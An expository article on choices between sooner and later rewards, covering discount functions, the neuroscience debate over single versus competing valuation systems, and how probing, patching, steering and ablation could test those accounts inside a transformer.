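# Single value signal or competing systems in models that choose between sooner and later rewards

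## Delayed-reward choices and how a transformer's internals are examined

A delayed-reward choice is a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later, such as $50 now or $100 in 30 days. Economists call this intertemporal choice, and since the 1930s they have had formulas that predict which option a chooser will take. These formulas don't specify how the chooser decides. On the single-value account, the chooser works out one value for each option, combining amount and delay, and takes the option with the higher value. On the competing-systems account, an impulsive process and a patient process value the options separately, one favouring the $50 and the other the $100, and the choice depends on their relative strength.

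Neuroscientists have argued since 2004 over whether the brain uses a single value signal or competing systems to choose between sooner and later rewards. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein still considered the question open in *Intertemporal choice* (2007). The same question applies to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can read every internal number while the network chooses, change any of them, and run the identical choice again, which nobody can do with a living brain.

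### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the fraction of a reward's value that remains when the reward arrives after a delay t. The subjective value of an option is then V = D(t) × r, where r is the amount in dollars. Economists usually apply a utility function to the amount first, because a second $50 may add less than the first, but this example leaves that step out. An immediate reward keeps its full value, so $50 now counts as 50, and the chooser waits for the later $100 only if D(30) is greater than one half.

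The oldest function in use is exponential, proposed by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give it as D(t) = (1/(1+ρ))^t, where ρ is the discount rate. Writing δ for 1/(1+ρ) shortens this to D(t) = δ^t, so each extra day of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion. With δ = 0.97 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100 × 0.97^30 = $40.10, and the chooser takes the $50. With δ = 0.98 it is worth $54.55, and the chooser waits. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Earlier economists had explained impatience by a mixture of motives, including the pain of self-denial and a weak imagination for future wants, and the exponential model combined them all into one number. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time preference proper from time discounting,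 which covers any reason for caring less about a later reward (including doubt that it will arrive). A fitted discount rate measures time discounting.

The hyperbolic function is V = r/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 0.05 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/2.5 = $40. In *The neural mechanisms of inter-temporal decision-making*, Peters and Büchel (2011) review the work on people and animals and report that this curve fits most data sets better than the exponential.

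The third function, the beta-delta model, sets D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period, so any delay multiplies a reward's value by β, and each unit of time multiplies it by a further δ. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took the form from a 1968 model of altruism between generations and applied it to conflicts within one person. He called it quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates the hyperbola but is nearly as easy to calculate with as the exponential. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.99^30 = $44.38.

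All three choosers take the $50, so this choice does not distinguish them. A better measure is the indifference point, the later amount at which the chooser is equally likely to wait or to take the sooner reward. For $50 now against a reward in 30 days, it is about $125 for the exponential and hyperbolic choosers and $113 for the beta-delta chooser. At 180 days, the exponential chooser would need roughly $12,000, the hyperbolic chooser $500 and the beta-delta chooser $509. Finding the shape of a discount function therefore requires measurements at several delays, and even then the hyperbolic and beta-delta results can be close.

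### Preference reversals

Delaying both rewards by another 60 days makes the choice $50 in 60 days or $100 in 90 days. The amounts and the 30-day gap stay the same.

| Discount function | $50 now | $100 in 30 days | $50 in 60 days | $100 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.97) | 50.00 | 40.10 | 8.04 | 6.45 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.05) | 50.00 | 40.00 | 12.50 | 18.18 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) | 50.00 | 44.38 | 16.41 | 24.28 |

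The exponential chooser still prefers the $50. The other two have switched to the $100, which is called a preference reversal. People break plans this way in daily life. Two months ahead, they intend to wait for the larger reward, but when the smaller one becomes available, they take it.

An exponential function with a single rate cannot produce this. If the sooner reward arrives after s days, the later option's value divided by the sooner option's is 100δ^(s+30) / 50δ^s, which equals 2δ^30 for every s. Under the hyperbolic function, the proportion of value lost per day is k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.05, it falls from 5% at the start to 2% by day 30 and below 1% by day 90. The extra 30 days therefore remove a larger proportion of the value when they begin today than when they begin in two months. For this chooser, both options are worth $33.33 when the $50 is 10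 days away, and it prefers to wait for the $100 when the $50 is further away than that.

In the beta-delta model, the switch happens as soon as the $50 is one day away, because β then applies to both rewards and cancels out of the comparison, leaving only exponential discounting. Berns and colleagues isolate the effect by setting β = 1/2 and δ = 1. An effort valued at −4 that later brings a reward of 6 seems worthwhile in advance, since ½(−4) + ½(6) = 1, but not at the moment of action, since −4 + ½(6) = −1.

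The timing of a preference reversal can distinguish hyperbolic from beta-delta discounting. Peters and Büchel give the example of someone who prefers €20 in one week to €25 in two weeks, but €25 in ten weeks to €20 in nine. A hyperbolic chooser with k above one third per week would make both choices. A beta-delta chooser who treats only today as immediate cannot, because all the rewards are delayed and β does not affect either comparison.

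A reversal does not show how many processes produced it. The hyperbolic chooser in the table reverses even though it computes only one value per option. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that exponential decay can also produce a reversal if the smaller, sooner reward decays at a faster rate than the larger, later one. That requires two values of k, whereas the hyperbola needs one. To learn more than the choices show, researchers have to examine the chooser's internals.

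### How a transformer reaches a one-word answer

Suppose the prompt offers option A, $50 now, and option B, $100 in 30 days, and asks for the letter alone. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A layer does this in two steps:

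h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the residual stream as the layer receives it. Attention moves information between positions. Its heads work in parallel, and each one calculates how much weight a position should give to every position it can draw on, then copies information across according to those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Because both steps only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have written so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out this sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, though their equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Writing the stream as a sum makes it feasible to ask how much a single component contributed to an answer.

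The answer depends on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. This stream initially contains no information about $100 or 30 days, so attention has to move that information from those tokens' positions. Amount and delay must both affect the choice between the two letters before the final output. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

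The usual measure of preference is the difference in log-probability between the two answers, log p(B) − log p(A). This equals the difference between their logits, because the normalizing term is the same for both and cancels. If the model gives B a probability of 0.60 and A a probability of 0.30, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69. The model is indifferent when the difference is zero, so a researcher can find an indifference point by raising the later amount until the difference crosses zero.

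In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures because components add to the residual stream, and those additions translate roughly into additions to the logit difference. A push of 2 logits, however, can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also note that an intervention that merely damages the model drives its answers towards equal probability, which changes the logit difference as if the intervention had a specific effect. In a delay choice, a damaged patient model would therefore appear to have become less patient. Examining the two log-probabilities separately provides a check for this.

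### Probes, patching, steering and ablation

Evidence about a model's internals is correlational if it shows that some quantity inside the model varies with the model's preference, and causal if it shows that changing the quantity changes the preference.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). An example is ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the residual stream at some layer and ŷ is the estimated subjective value of an option. If the probe predicts well on prompts it has not seen, the quantity is readable at that layer. This evidence is correlational, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons why it doesn't show that the model uses the quantity. Later layers may not use the information. The probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the target. For example, if every prompt offers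 $100 and only the delay varies, a probe trained on value can succeed by reading the delay. A very flexible probe may also calculate the quantity itself from information that the model represents separately, so they recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

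Activation patching compares two prompts that should differ only in the thing under study. For example, both prompts might offer $50 now, with the alternative being $100 in 30 days in the first and $100 in 300 days in the second. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second while overwriting one chosen activation with its saved value, and records the difference in log-probability between the two choices. If this difference is normally +1.5 in favour of waiting on the first prompt and −1.0 on the second, a patch that raises the second to +1.0 restores 80% of the gap. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the activation was sufficient to bring it back in that context. The reverse patch, from the long-delay run into the short-delay run, shows whether the activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

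Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. When the output needs two components together, breaking either one has an effect, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one works, and breaking one seems harmless because the other still functions. Both directions trace only what differs between the two prompts, so the pair above can find where the model handles delay but will miss a component that handles only the amount.

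Patching one place at a time also cannot show, in general, whether one component's effect depends on another's, which matters when the question is whether two processes work separately. If replacing the output of one attention head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the head may not contribute the same amount when a head in an earlier layer has changed as well. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove this limit for idealised connections in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. The direct test is to change both heads in the same run. When they did this on a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. However, that circuit picks the right name to complete a sentence, so its near-independence is not evidence that components that weigh money against time are also independent. Patching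 results also assume that the patch has not activated a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, as *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability research, points out.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs: h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is often the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another, or the weights of a trained probe. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) built its vector from two-way questions about short and long time horizons, then tested it on a new task, choices about money, in a model from the open-weight Qwen3 family. At the strongest setting, the later reward needed for the model to choose it was 4.9 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering (the median across delays), and more than 56 times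 as large for a ten-year delay. A random vector gave no consistent pattern of this kind. Such a result is good evidence that the direction can influence the choice, but weaker evidence about how the model chooses without steering, because an added vector can affect several features at once or affect the output by an unusual route. The layers where probes are most accurate can also differ from those where steering works best. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), probes for short- versus long-term preference in a small Qwen3 model were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22.

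In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, or removes a single direction w from the residual stream by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the model then stops responding to delay, the component or direction was necessary for that response. This result means little unless the model's other abilities survive, because zeroing an activation can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and a general breakdown also abolishes sensitivity to delay. An ablation without effect is ambiguous too, because transformers often contain backup components that compensate when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls for four results before anyone claims to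 have found a mechanism: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

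## The dispute in neuroscience over one value signal or two systems

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen tested whether the two parameters of the beta-delta model correspond to two sets of brain regions. They expected limbic regions, which respond strongly to reward, to produce the extra weight people put on immediate rewards (beta). They expected the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, to produce the steadier discounting of all later rewards (delta). Their experiment became the standard evidence for the competing-systems account, and much of the later research is a reply to it.

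### The 2004 experiment and its repeat with juice

Fourteen Princeton students each made about 40 choices between a sooner and a later reward in a functional MRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The sooner reward was between $5 and $40 and came the same day, in two weeks or in a month. The later reward was 1% to 50% larger and came two weeks or a month after the sooner one, but never more than six weeks after the experiment. At the end, each student drew one of their own choices at random and received the amount they had chosen as an Amazon gift certificate, emailed on the date it was due.

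The researchers first looked for regions that were more active when a choice included money today than when both rewards were delayed. They found five, but left the one in the left hippocampus out of the later analyses because its activity followed a different course over time. They called the other four the beta areas: the ventral striatum, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. They then looked for regions that were active during every choice, whatever the delays. These included visual and motor areas, which any task with a screen and buttons would engage, so the researchers compared hard choices with easy ones. In the hard choices, the later reward was 5% to 25% larger, and the students' preferences varied and they took 3.95 seconds on average. In the easy choices, the difference was smaller or larger than that, and the students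 nearly all agreed and took 3.42 seconds. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were more active in the hard choices, while the visual and motor areas were not. The researchers called these prefrontal and parietal regions the delta areas.

Finally, they compared activity in the two sets of areas during choices that included money today. When students chose the later reward, the delta areas were more active than the beta areas. When they took the money today, activity in the two sets was about equal. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the two systems compete and the more active one determines the choice.

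The evidence for a patient system is weaker than the evidence for an impulsive one. The delta areas were identified by their similar response to all choices regardless of delay and their stronger response to hard ones, but a region involved only in arithmetic or in keeping both offers in mind would also meet these criteria. The researchers acknowledged in a note that their final comparison did not require activity in either system to reflect the value of an option. They thought it less likely that the delta areas merely hold back an impulse towards immediate money, because the same areas were active in choices between rewards in one month and in six weeks, when there should be little impulse to hold back.

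McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time discounting for primary rewards*, repeated the experiment with drinks. Thirsty participants chose between small amounts of juice or water, such as 2 ml now or 3 ml in 5 minutes. As before, limbic regions were more active when one of the drinks was immediate, lateral prefrontal and parietal regions responded to all choices alike, and the relative activity of the two sets predicted what people chose. In a second experiment, the researchers delayed every drink by 10 minutes. Limbic regions now responded no more to choices that included the earliest available drink than to choices between later ones, so being the soonest reward on offer was not enough to produce the limbic response. This makes "immediate" hard to define, since juice 10 minutes away did not count as immediate, although a gift certificate emailed after the scan had in 2004.

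### Why a value region can look like an immediacy region

A choice that includes an immediate reward usually offers more subjective value than the same choice postponed. The table shows this for a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.02 per day.

| Pair of rewards | Value of the sooner | Value of the later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 today, $30 in 14 days | 20.00 | 23.44 | 43.44 |
| $20 in 28 days, $30 in 42 days | 12.82 | 16.30 | 29.12 |

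A region that tracks only the summed value would respond about a third less to the delayed pair. If a researcher compared choices with and without money today, this region would appear to specialise in immediate rewards. The problem remains if the better option's value is used instead of the sum, because that value also falls, from 23.44 to 16.30.

The same confound could explain the juice results. Suppose a thirsty person has a k of 0.2 per minute, so that a drink 5 minutes away keeps half its value. The choice between 2 ml now and 3 ml in 5 minutes then has a summed value of 3.50. Delaying both drinks by 10 minutes lowers the sum to 1.42, and delaying them by 20 minutes lowers it to 0.90. The sum falls by 2.08 over the first 10 minutes but by only 0.52 over the next 10. A region that tracked value alone would show a large difference in the first juice experiment and a difference a quarter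 as large in the second, which would be much easier to miss.

The 2004 researchers tried to correct for this problem. They estimated the value of the better option in each pair, removed its effect statistically, and found that the beta areas still responded to immediacy. But their estimate used a single exponential rate, 7.5% per week, for all 14 students. For the pairs in the table, that rate reduces the better option's value by 25% when the choice moves back 28 days, whereas the hyperbolic chooser's value falls by 30%. Some of the effect of value could therefore remain in the data and look like an effect of immediacy. The error would be larger for a student whose discount rate was far from the average.

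### Activity that follows each person's own discounting

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher avoided the confound by offering $20 immediately in every choice, against a larger amount after a delay of between 6 hours and 6 months. Activity in a region that responds only to the presence of immediate money should stay the same across these choices, while activity in a region that tracks subjective value should change with the delayed offer.

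Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, describe the results for ten people, who each made between 576 and 720 choices and received some of their chosen amounts on a debit card. The researchers found each person's indifference point at six delays and fitted a discount function to these points. A hyperbola fitted better than an exponential, and the most impulsive person's discount rate, k, was more than ten times the most patient person's. Brain scans showed that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the subjective value of the delayed reward, calculated from each person's choices. Activity in these regions did not reflect steeper or shallower discounting than the person's choices did.

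These are nearly the same regions as the beta areas. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues, 2015) lists both sets, and the only difference is that the beta list adds the medial orbitofrontal cortex. The two sides mostly agree about where the activity is but disagree about what it represents. Kable and Glimcher's result is hard to reconcile with the view that these regions value only immediate rewards, because activity there tracked rewards up to six months away.

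Glimcher and colleagues argue that the 2004 experiment lacked the critical test. Evidence for separate systems would be a brain region whose activity discounts delayed rewards faster than the person's choices do, or several regions that discount at different rates. They found neither in their own experiment. But a scanner averages over a very large number of neurons at each point. If neurons that discount steeply were mixed with neurons that discount shallowly in one region, the average could match the person's overall rate and hide the difference.

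Because every choice included $20 now, this first experiment also couldn't show whether an immediate reward adds anything beyond its value. Glimcher and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they added 60 days to both delays in half of the choices. Someone with k = 0.02, for example, is indifferent between $20 now and $32 in 30 days. If people discount hyperbolically from today, that person should need only $25.45 in 90 days to match $20 in 60 days. The beta-delta model also predicts more patience after the shift. But people were just as impatient as before. The same hyperbola described their choices when it started at day 60 instead of today, so the person in this example would still want $32.

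Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, conclude that people discount relative to the soonest available reward, even if that reward is itself delayed. This conflicts with the usual finding that people become more patient when both rewards move further away, and they report that their participants did not necessarily make the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts. If the impulsive system responds only to immediate rewards, the conclusion also conflicts with the competing-systems account, because that system should not have influenced choices in which the soonest reward was 60 days away.

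The scans from these two-delay choices showed that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed subjective value in both kinds of choice and did not depend on whether an immediate reward was present. Overall activity was lower when both rewards were delayed, even though the choices were just as impatient. To explain this, Glimcher and colleagues proposed a model with two stages. In the first stage, the striatum represents each option as d × u, where u grows with the amount and d falls exponentially with the delay. In the second, the parietal cortex divides each option's signal by a weighted sum of both signals:

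a₁ = d₁u₁ / (w₁d₁u₁ + w₂d₂u₂ + C)

Here a₁ is the rescaled signal for option 1, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and C is a constant. Adding 60 days to both delays multiplies d₁ and d₂ by the same fraction. If C is small, that fraction cancels, so the choice stays the same while activity in the striatum falls. The model's two regions have different patterns of activity, but it is still a single-value account because both regions carry out steps in one calculation.

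### Separate signals for amount, delay and self-control

Several later findings fall between the two accounts. Ballard and Knutson (2009), in *Dissociable neural representations of future reward magnitude and delay during temporal discounting*, found that regions receiving dopamine from the midbrain were more sensitive to the size of a future reward, while lateral cortical regions were more sensitive to its delay and became less active as the delay grew. Different regions therefore respond more to size or to delay, but both are features of the same reward, and a chooser needs both to calculate a single value.

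Ballard and Knutson's comparison between people is also evidence against a simple impulsive system. In more impulsive people, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded less to the size of future rewards. If this region pushed people towards immediate money, one might expect it to respond more strongly in more impulsive people. The result suggests instead that impulsive people are less moved by what they could gain by waiting.

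A second compromise keeps one value signal and makes self-control an adjustment to it. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters who were choosing between foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, followed the value of the food for all the dieters. It reflected both taste and health in those who turned down tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in those who did not. The lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when dieters used self-control. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this model for delayed rewards, in which the ventromedial region combines attributes such as amount and delay, and the lateral region changes the result in favour of the future.

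The single-value and competing-systems accounts can use the same equation. Suppose a cake scores +3 for taste and −4 for health, and the dieter's value for it is taste + w × health. With w = 0.2, the cake is worth 2.2 and the dieter eats it. With w = 1, it is worth −1 and the dieter refuses. These numbers could also describe an impulsive system that values taste and a patient system that values health, with w as the patient system's relative strength. The accounts differ on whether each valuation exists as a separate signal that could control the choice without the other.

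Economides, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, looked for such separate signals with a game in which immediate and long-term value often conflicted. In each round, 23 participants saw seven to nine offers of 3, 5 or 7 tokens and could accept only four to six of them. At first, all three offers were equally likely, for an average of 5 tokens. But after the first offer, accepting a 7 before rejecting at least three offers made 90% of later offers worth 3 tokens, which reduced their average to 3.3. Accepting a 5 too early reduced it only to 4.5. Early in a round, participants could therefore earn more tokens overall by taking a 5 and refusing a 7.

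Participants accepted too many early 7s, and both immediate and long-term value influenced their decisions. In the anterior caudate, part of the striatum, activity mainly followed the number of tokens on offer, with a smaller contribution from long-term value. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity followed long-term value, and the number of tokens on offer explained no additional activity. The caudate signal was weaker and the ventromedial signal stronger when participants resisted a tempting 7 than when they took it. That comparison used only 15 participants because the others responded too consistently to early 7s.

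Economides and colleagues say that these separate signals fit competing systems better. They add that a single value signal could also explain the ventromedial result, because long-term value in their game includes the immediate tokens, so this region may be where all the values are combined. The game also lasts only seconds, and greedy choices lead to worse offers, so its long-term value isn't the value of a delayed payment. Another problem for the competing-systems account is that the medial prefrontal cortex was assigned to the impulsive system in 2004, while here a nearby region carries the long-term value. If both findings are right, knowing that a signal is "medial prefrontal" isn't enough to tell which system it belongs to.

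Activity can also differ between brain regions for reasons unrelated to whether a reward comes sooner or later. *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* (2022) found that activity followed discounted reward in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and discounted effort in the anterior insula, while the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responded to both. In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* (2024), 28 people discounted food more steeply than money. An exponential function described both, but different regions were active for the two rewards, including the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for money and the left temporoparietal junction for food. A difference in location is therefore weak evidence for separate impulsive and patient systems unless the experiment holds the type of reward and the kind of cost constant.

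### What stimulation, brain damage and tempting cues rule out

The scans discussed so far are correlational. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues briefly disrupted the lateral prefrontal cortex with repeated magnetic pulses. After stimulation on the left side, but not the right, people chose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often. Disrupting the left side did not change choices between two delayed rewards or how people rated the rewards one at a time.

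This result shows that the left lateral prefrontal cortex affects choices about delayed rewards and is not merely active during them. It also counts against the view that this region calculates the value of all delayed rewards, since disrupting it would then have changed choices between two delayed rewards as well. The unchanged ratings are a problem for the self-control model, because if the region adjusts the value signal, disrupting it should lower the ratings of delayed rewards. A defender of the model could reply that rating one reward involves no temptation, so the region makes no adjustment. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the region was restraining a separate impulsive system or helping people to act on a single value.

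Ciaramelli and colleagues studied 12 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and 41 healthy people. Both groups made hypothetical choices between smaller immediate rewards and larger ones at delays of up to 10 years. The larger, later reward was €80 or $100 in one set of choices and €1,500 or $2,000 in the other. Healthy people discounted the large amounts less steeply than the small ones, as people usually do. The patients discounted both at similar rates, so they were more impatient than the healthy group for large amounts but not for small ones. Four patients also had some damage in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded them.

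If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were part of a system that pulls people towards immediate rewards, damage to it should make them more patient. When the damage had any effect, it made them less patient, which rules out that role for the region as a whole. The patients also didn't adjust for reward size as healthy people do, which fits the view that the region helps calculate value. Ciaramelli and colleagues suggest that large rewards no longer seemed valuable enough to trigger self-control in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They cite other work in which briefly disrupting the lateral region also weakened the effect of reward size.

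The same study is evidence against the ventromedial prefrontal cortex being the only place where the brain calculates value. In half of the choices, participants first imagined a personal event at the time of the delayed reward, which made both groups more patient. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more patient, the average rise was 0.26 in healthy people and 0.17 in patients. The study had too few patients to show that these effects were equal, and a Bayesian comparison only slightly favoured no difference, but the patients clearly took the imagined future into account. Their preferences were as orderly as those of healthy people when they did not first imagine an event. When they did, they more often valued a reward more at a longer delay than at a shorter one, which may mean that they had trouble combining the imagined event with everything else.

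In these studies, stimulation and lesions both made people less patient. If two systems compete, disabling the impulsive one should also be able to make people more patient, while the patient one keeps working. Without that result, the studies do not show a double dissociation. Both kinds of study are compatible with a single value signal and a separate process for self-control.

The 2004 researchers also predicted that if limbic activity produces impatience, anything else that raises it should make people impatient too, including the sight or smell of something desirable. They pointed to heroin users, who discount money more steeply while craving the drug. Knauth, Mathar and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in 38 healthy men in a preregistered study, *Erotic cue exposure increases neural reward responses without modulating temporal discounting*. Erotic images raised activity in reward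 regions, but the men then discounted money no more steeply than after neutral images. More activity in these regions is therefore not always enough to make people impatient. The men made their choices after seeing the images, so the test could have missed an effect that fades quickly.

### Many discount rates, or no value signal

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to many of the regions in this dispute. They respond to reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it gets or now expects. By the late 2000s, recordings from monkeys and rats had shown that the neurons' response to a cue for reward shrinks as the delay grows, in parallel with the animal's own discounting. That fits a single-value account, but those analyses mostly used the average response across neurons, and individual neurons turned out to differ.

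In 2025, two teams reported in *Nature* that dopamine neurons in mice discount at many different rates. Paul Masset and colleagues measured individual neurons in two tasks and found that those that discounted steeply in one tended to do so in the other, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that the neurons differ in how steeply they discount and in how they respond to the size of a reward. The team could use less than half a second of activity across the population to reconstruct when rewards were likely to come and how large they would be, information that a single average value would have lost.

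*Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards* (2007) had earlier reported similar evidence in people. It compared striatal activity with predictions of reward at several discount rates, and linked the ventral striatum to short-term prediction and the dorsal striatum to long-term prediction. The researchers also changed participants' levels of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. This affected the striatal signals but had no detectable effect on how often people chose the large reward. Brain signals for different timescales can therefore change in strength without a visible change in choice.

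Many discount rates inside the brain are compatible with one value signal at the end. Suppose three neurons discount exponentially and keep 99%, 95% and 80% of a reward's value per day. Their average loses 8.7% on the first day but only 1.9% between day 30 and day 31, because by then the steepest neuron contributes almost nothing. The average of several steady discounters therefore has the falling discount rate that is typical of a hyperbola. With infinitely many rates in the right proportions, the match is exact. If the share of neurons with rate λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), then their average is

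∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is the hyperbolic discount function.

This weakens the test that Glimcher and colleagues proposed in 2007. They said that finding different discount rates in different parts of the brain would be evidence for separate systems, and the mouse neurons do have different rates. But if the brain averages these signals before it chooses, each option still has only one value. The competing-systems account also requires that a group of steep signals and a group of shallow ones affect the choice separately. The 2025 experiments did not test this, since they measured prediction errors about expected rewards, not choices between a sooner and a later reward.

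Some researchers doubt that the brain calculates value at all. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the evidence for economic value in the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex, is weaker than most neuroscientists assume. An animal can learn which action to take without assigning a number to each option, or it can compare the options attribute by attribute. Activity that correlates with value may reflect something else that varies with value, such as attention. If they are right, both sides of the dispute have been looking for signals that don't exist.

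*Brain Activity in Valuation Regions While Thinking About the Future* gives this doubt some support. People in the study judged how long various future intervals felt, with no reward on offer, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum still predicted how steeply they discounted. Activity was lower for longer intervals in steep discounters and higher for longer intervals in shallow ones. So some of the activity that researchers interpret as the value of a delayed reward could be a response to the delay alone. This is less of a problem for Kable and Glimcher's experiment, which varied the amount as well as the delay. But varying the amount doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, because people may pay more attention to better offers.

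Research on habits raises a related question. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, describe the standard test for a habit. A rat learns to press a lever for sunflower seeds, and the experimenter then pairs the seeds with a drug that causes nausea. If the rat still presses the lever when the seeds no longer appeal to it, it is acting out of habit. Researchers disagree about whether such habits rely on a value stored from the past or on repetition alone, which would involve no value. An impulsive process could likewise be a learned response to words like "now" or "today", regardless of the amount of the reward.

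Wang and Monterosso argue that most everyday bad habits aren't purely automatic. Smokers, for example, are more likely to abstain if they receive a small payment for each day without smoking, so they still respond to incentives. Wang and Monterosso attribute the pull of such habits largely to the high value of immediate rewards compared with later ones, and they discuss ways of describing a choice that shift this balance. Their argument supports a role for value in impulsive choice, but it doesn't require separate systems, since describing a choice differently could also change a single value signal.

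### Design lessons for a test of either account

Experimenters need to vary immediacy while holding subjective value constant. For the chooser with k = 0.02, $20 today and $30 in 14 days are worth the same as $31.20 in 28 days and $43.13 in 42 days, respectively. A region that tracks only value should respond alike to the two pairs. If a region responds differently, the cause could be immediacy or the raw amounts, which add up to $50 in the first pair and $74.33 in the second. The experiment therefore also needs choices in which the amounts change and neither reward is immediate.

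These matched pairs work only for someone with that discount rate. For a more patient person with k = 0.005, the delayed pair would be worth 31% more than the pair that includes money today. A region that tracks value would then be more active for the delayed pair, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it specialises in delayed rewards. Researchers should first measure each chooser's indifference points and set the amounts to match. They should also measure these points with both rewards delayed, since Glimcher and colleagues found that a discount function measured with the sooner reward available today can fail to predict choices in which the sooner reward is 60 days away.

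A test also needs questions with obvious answers. If an intervention changes the answers to these, it has probably damaged the ability to read or compare the offers, and a change in patience means little. The 2004 experiment began with two such questions. One offered $27.10 in two weeks or the same amount a month later, and the other offered $0.16 today or $34.04 in six weeks. All the students chose sensibly. However, the sooner reward was always on the left, and choosing it always meant pressing the same button, so the comparison between sooner and later choices was also a comparison between left and right. Randomizing the sides removes this problem.

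Figner and colleagues took three measurements that intervention studies would do well to copy: choices that include an immediate reward, choices between delayed rewards, and ratings of single rewards. Disabling an impulsive system that responds only to immediate rewards should make people more patient when one of the options is immediate and have no effect when both are delayed. Disabling a system that values delayed rewards should affect both kinds of choice and lower the ratings of delayed rewards. Damage to a single value signal should disturb all three measurements and make people worse at telling large rewards from small ones, even when there is no delay.

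## What each account predicts inside a transformer

To test the two accounts in a transformer, researchers need to write each one as a computation with specific intermediate steps. The two computations can produce identical choices, so the useful predictions are about those steps.

### Both accounts as equations

On the single-value account, the network calculates V = D(t) × r for each option and then compares the results. Rodriguez, Turner and McClure (2014), in *Intertemporal Choice as Discounted Value Accumulation*, treat these as separate processes, one that combines size and delay into a subjective value and one that selects a reward by comparing values. For the comparison, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, use a logistic rule:

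p(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(V_later − V_sooner)))

A larger σ means the chooser picks the higher-valued option more consistently. If a transformer works this way, the difference in log-probability between its two answers equals σ(V_later − V_sooner).

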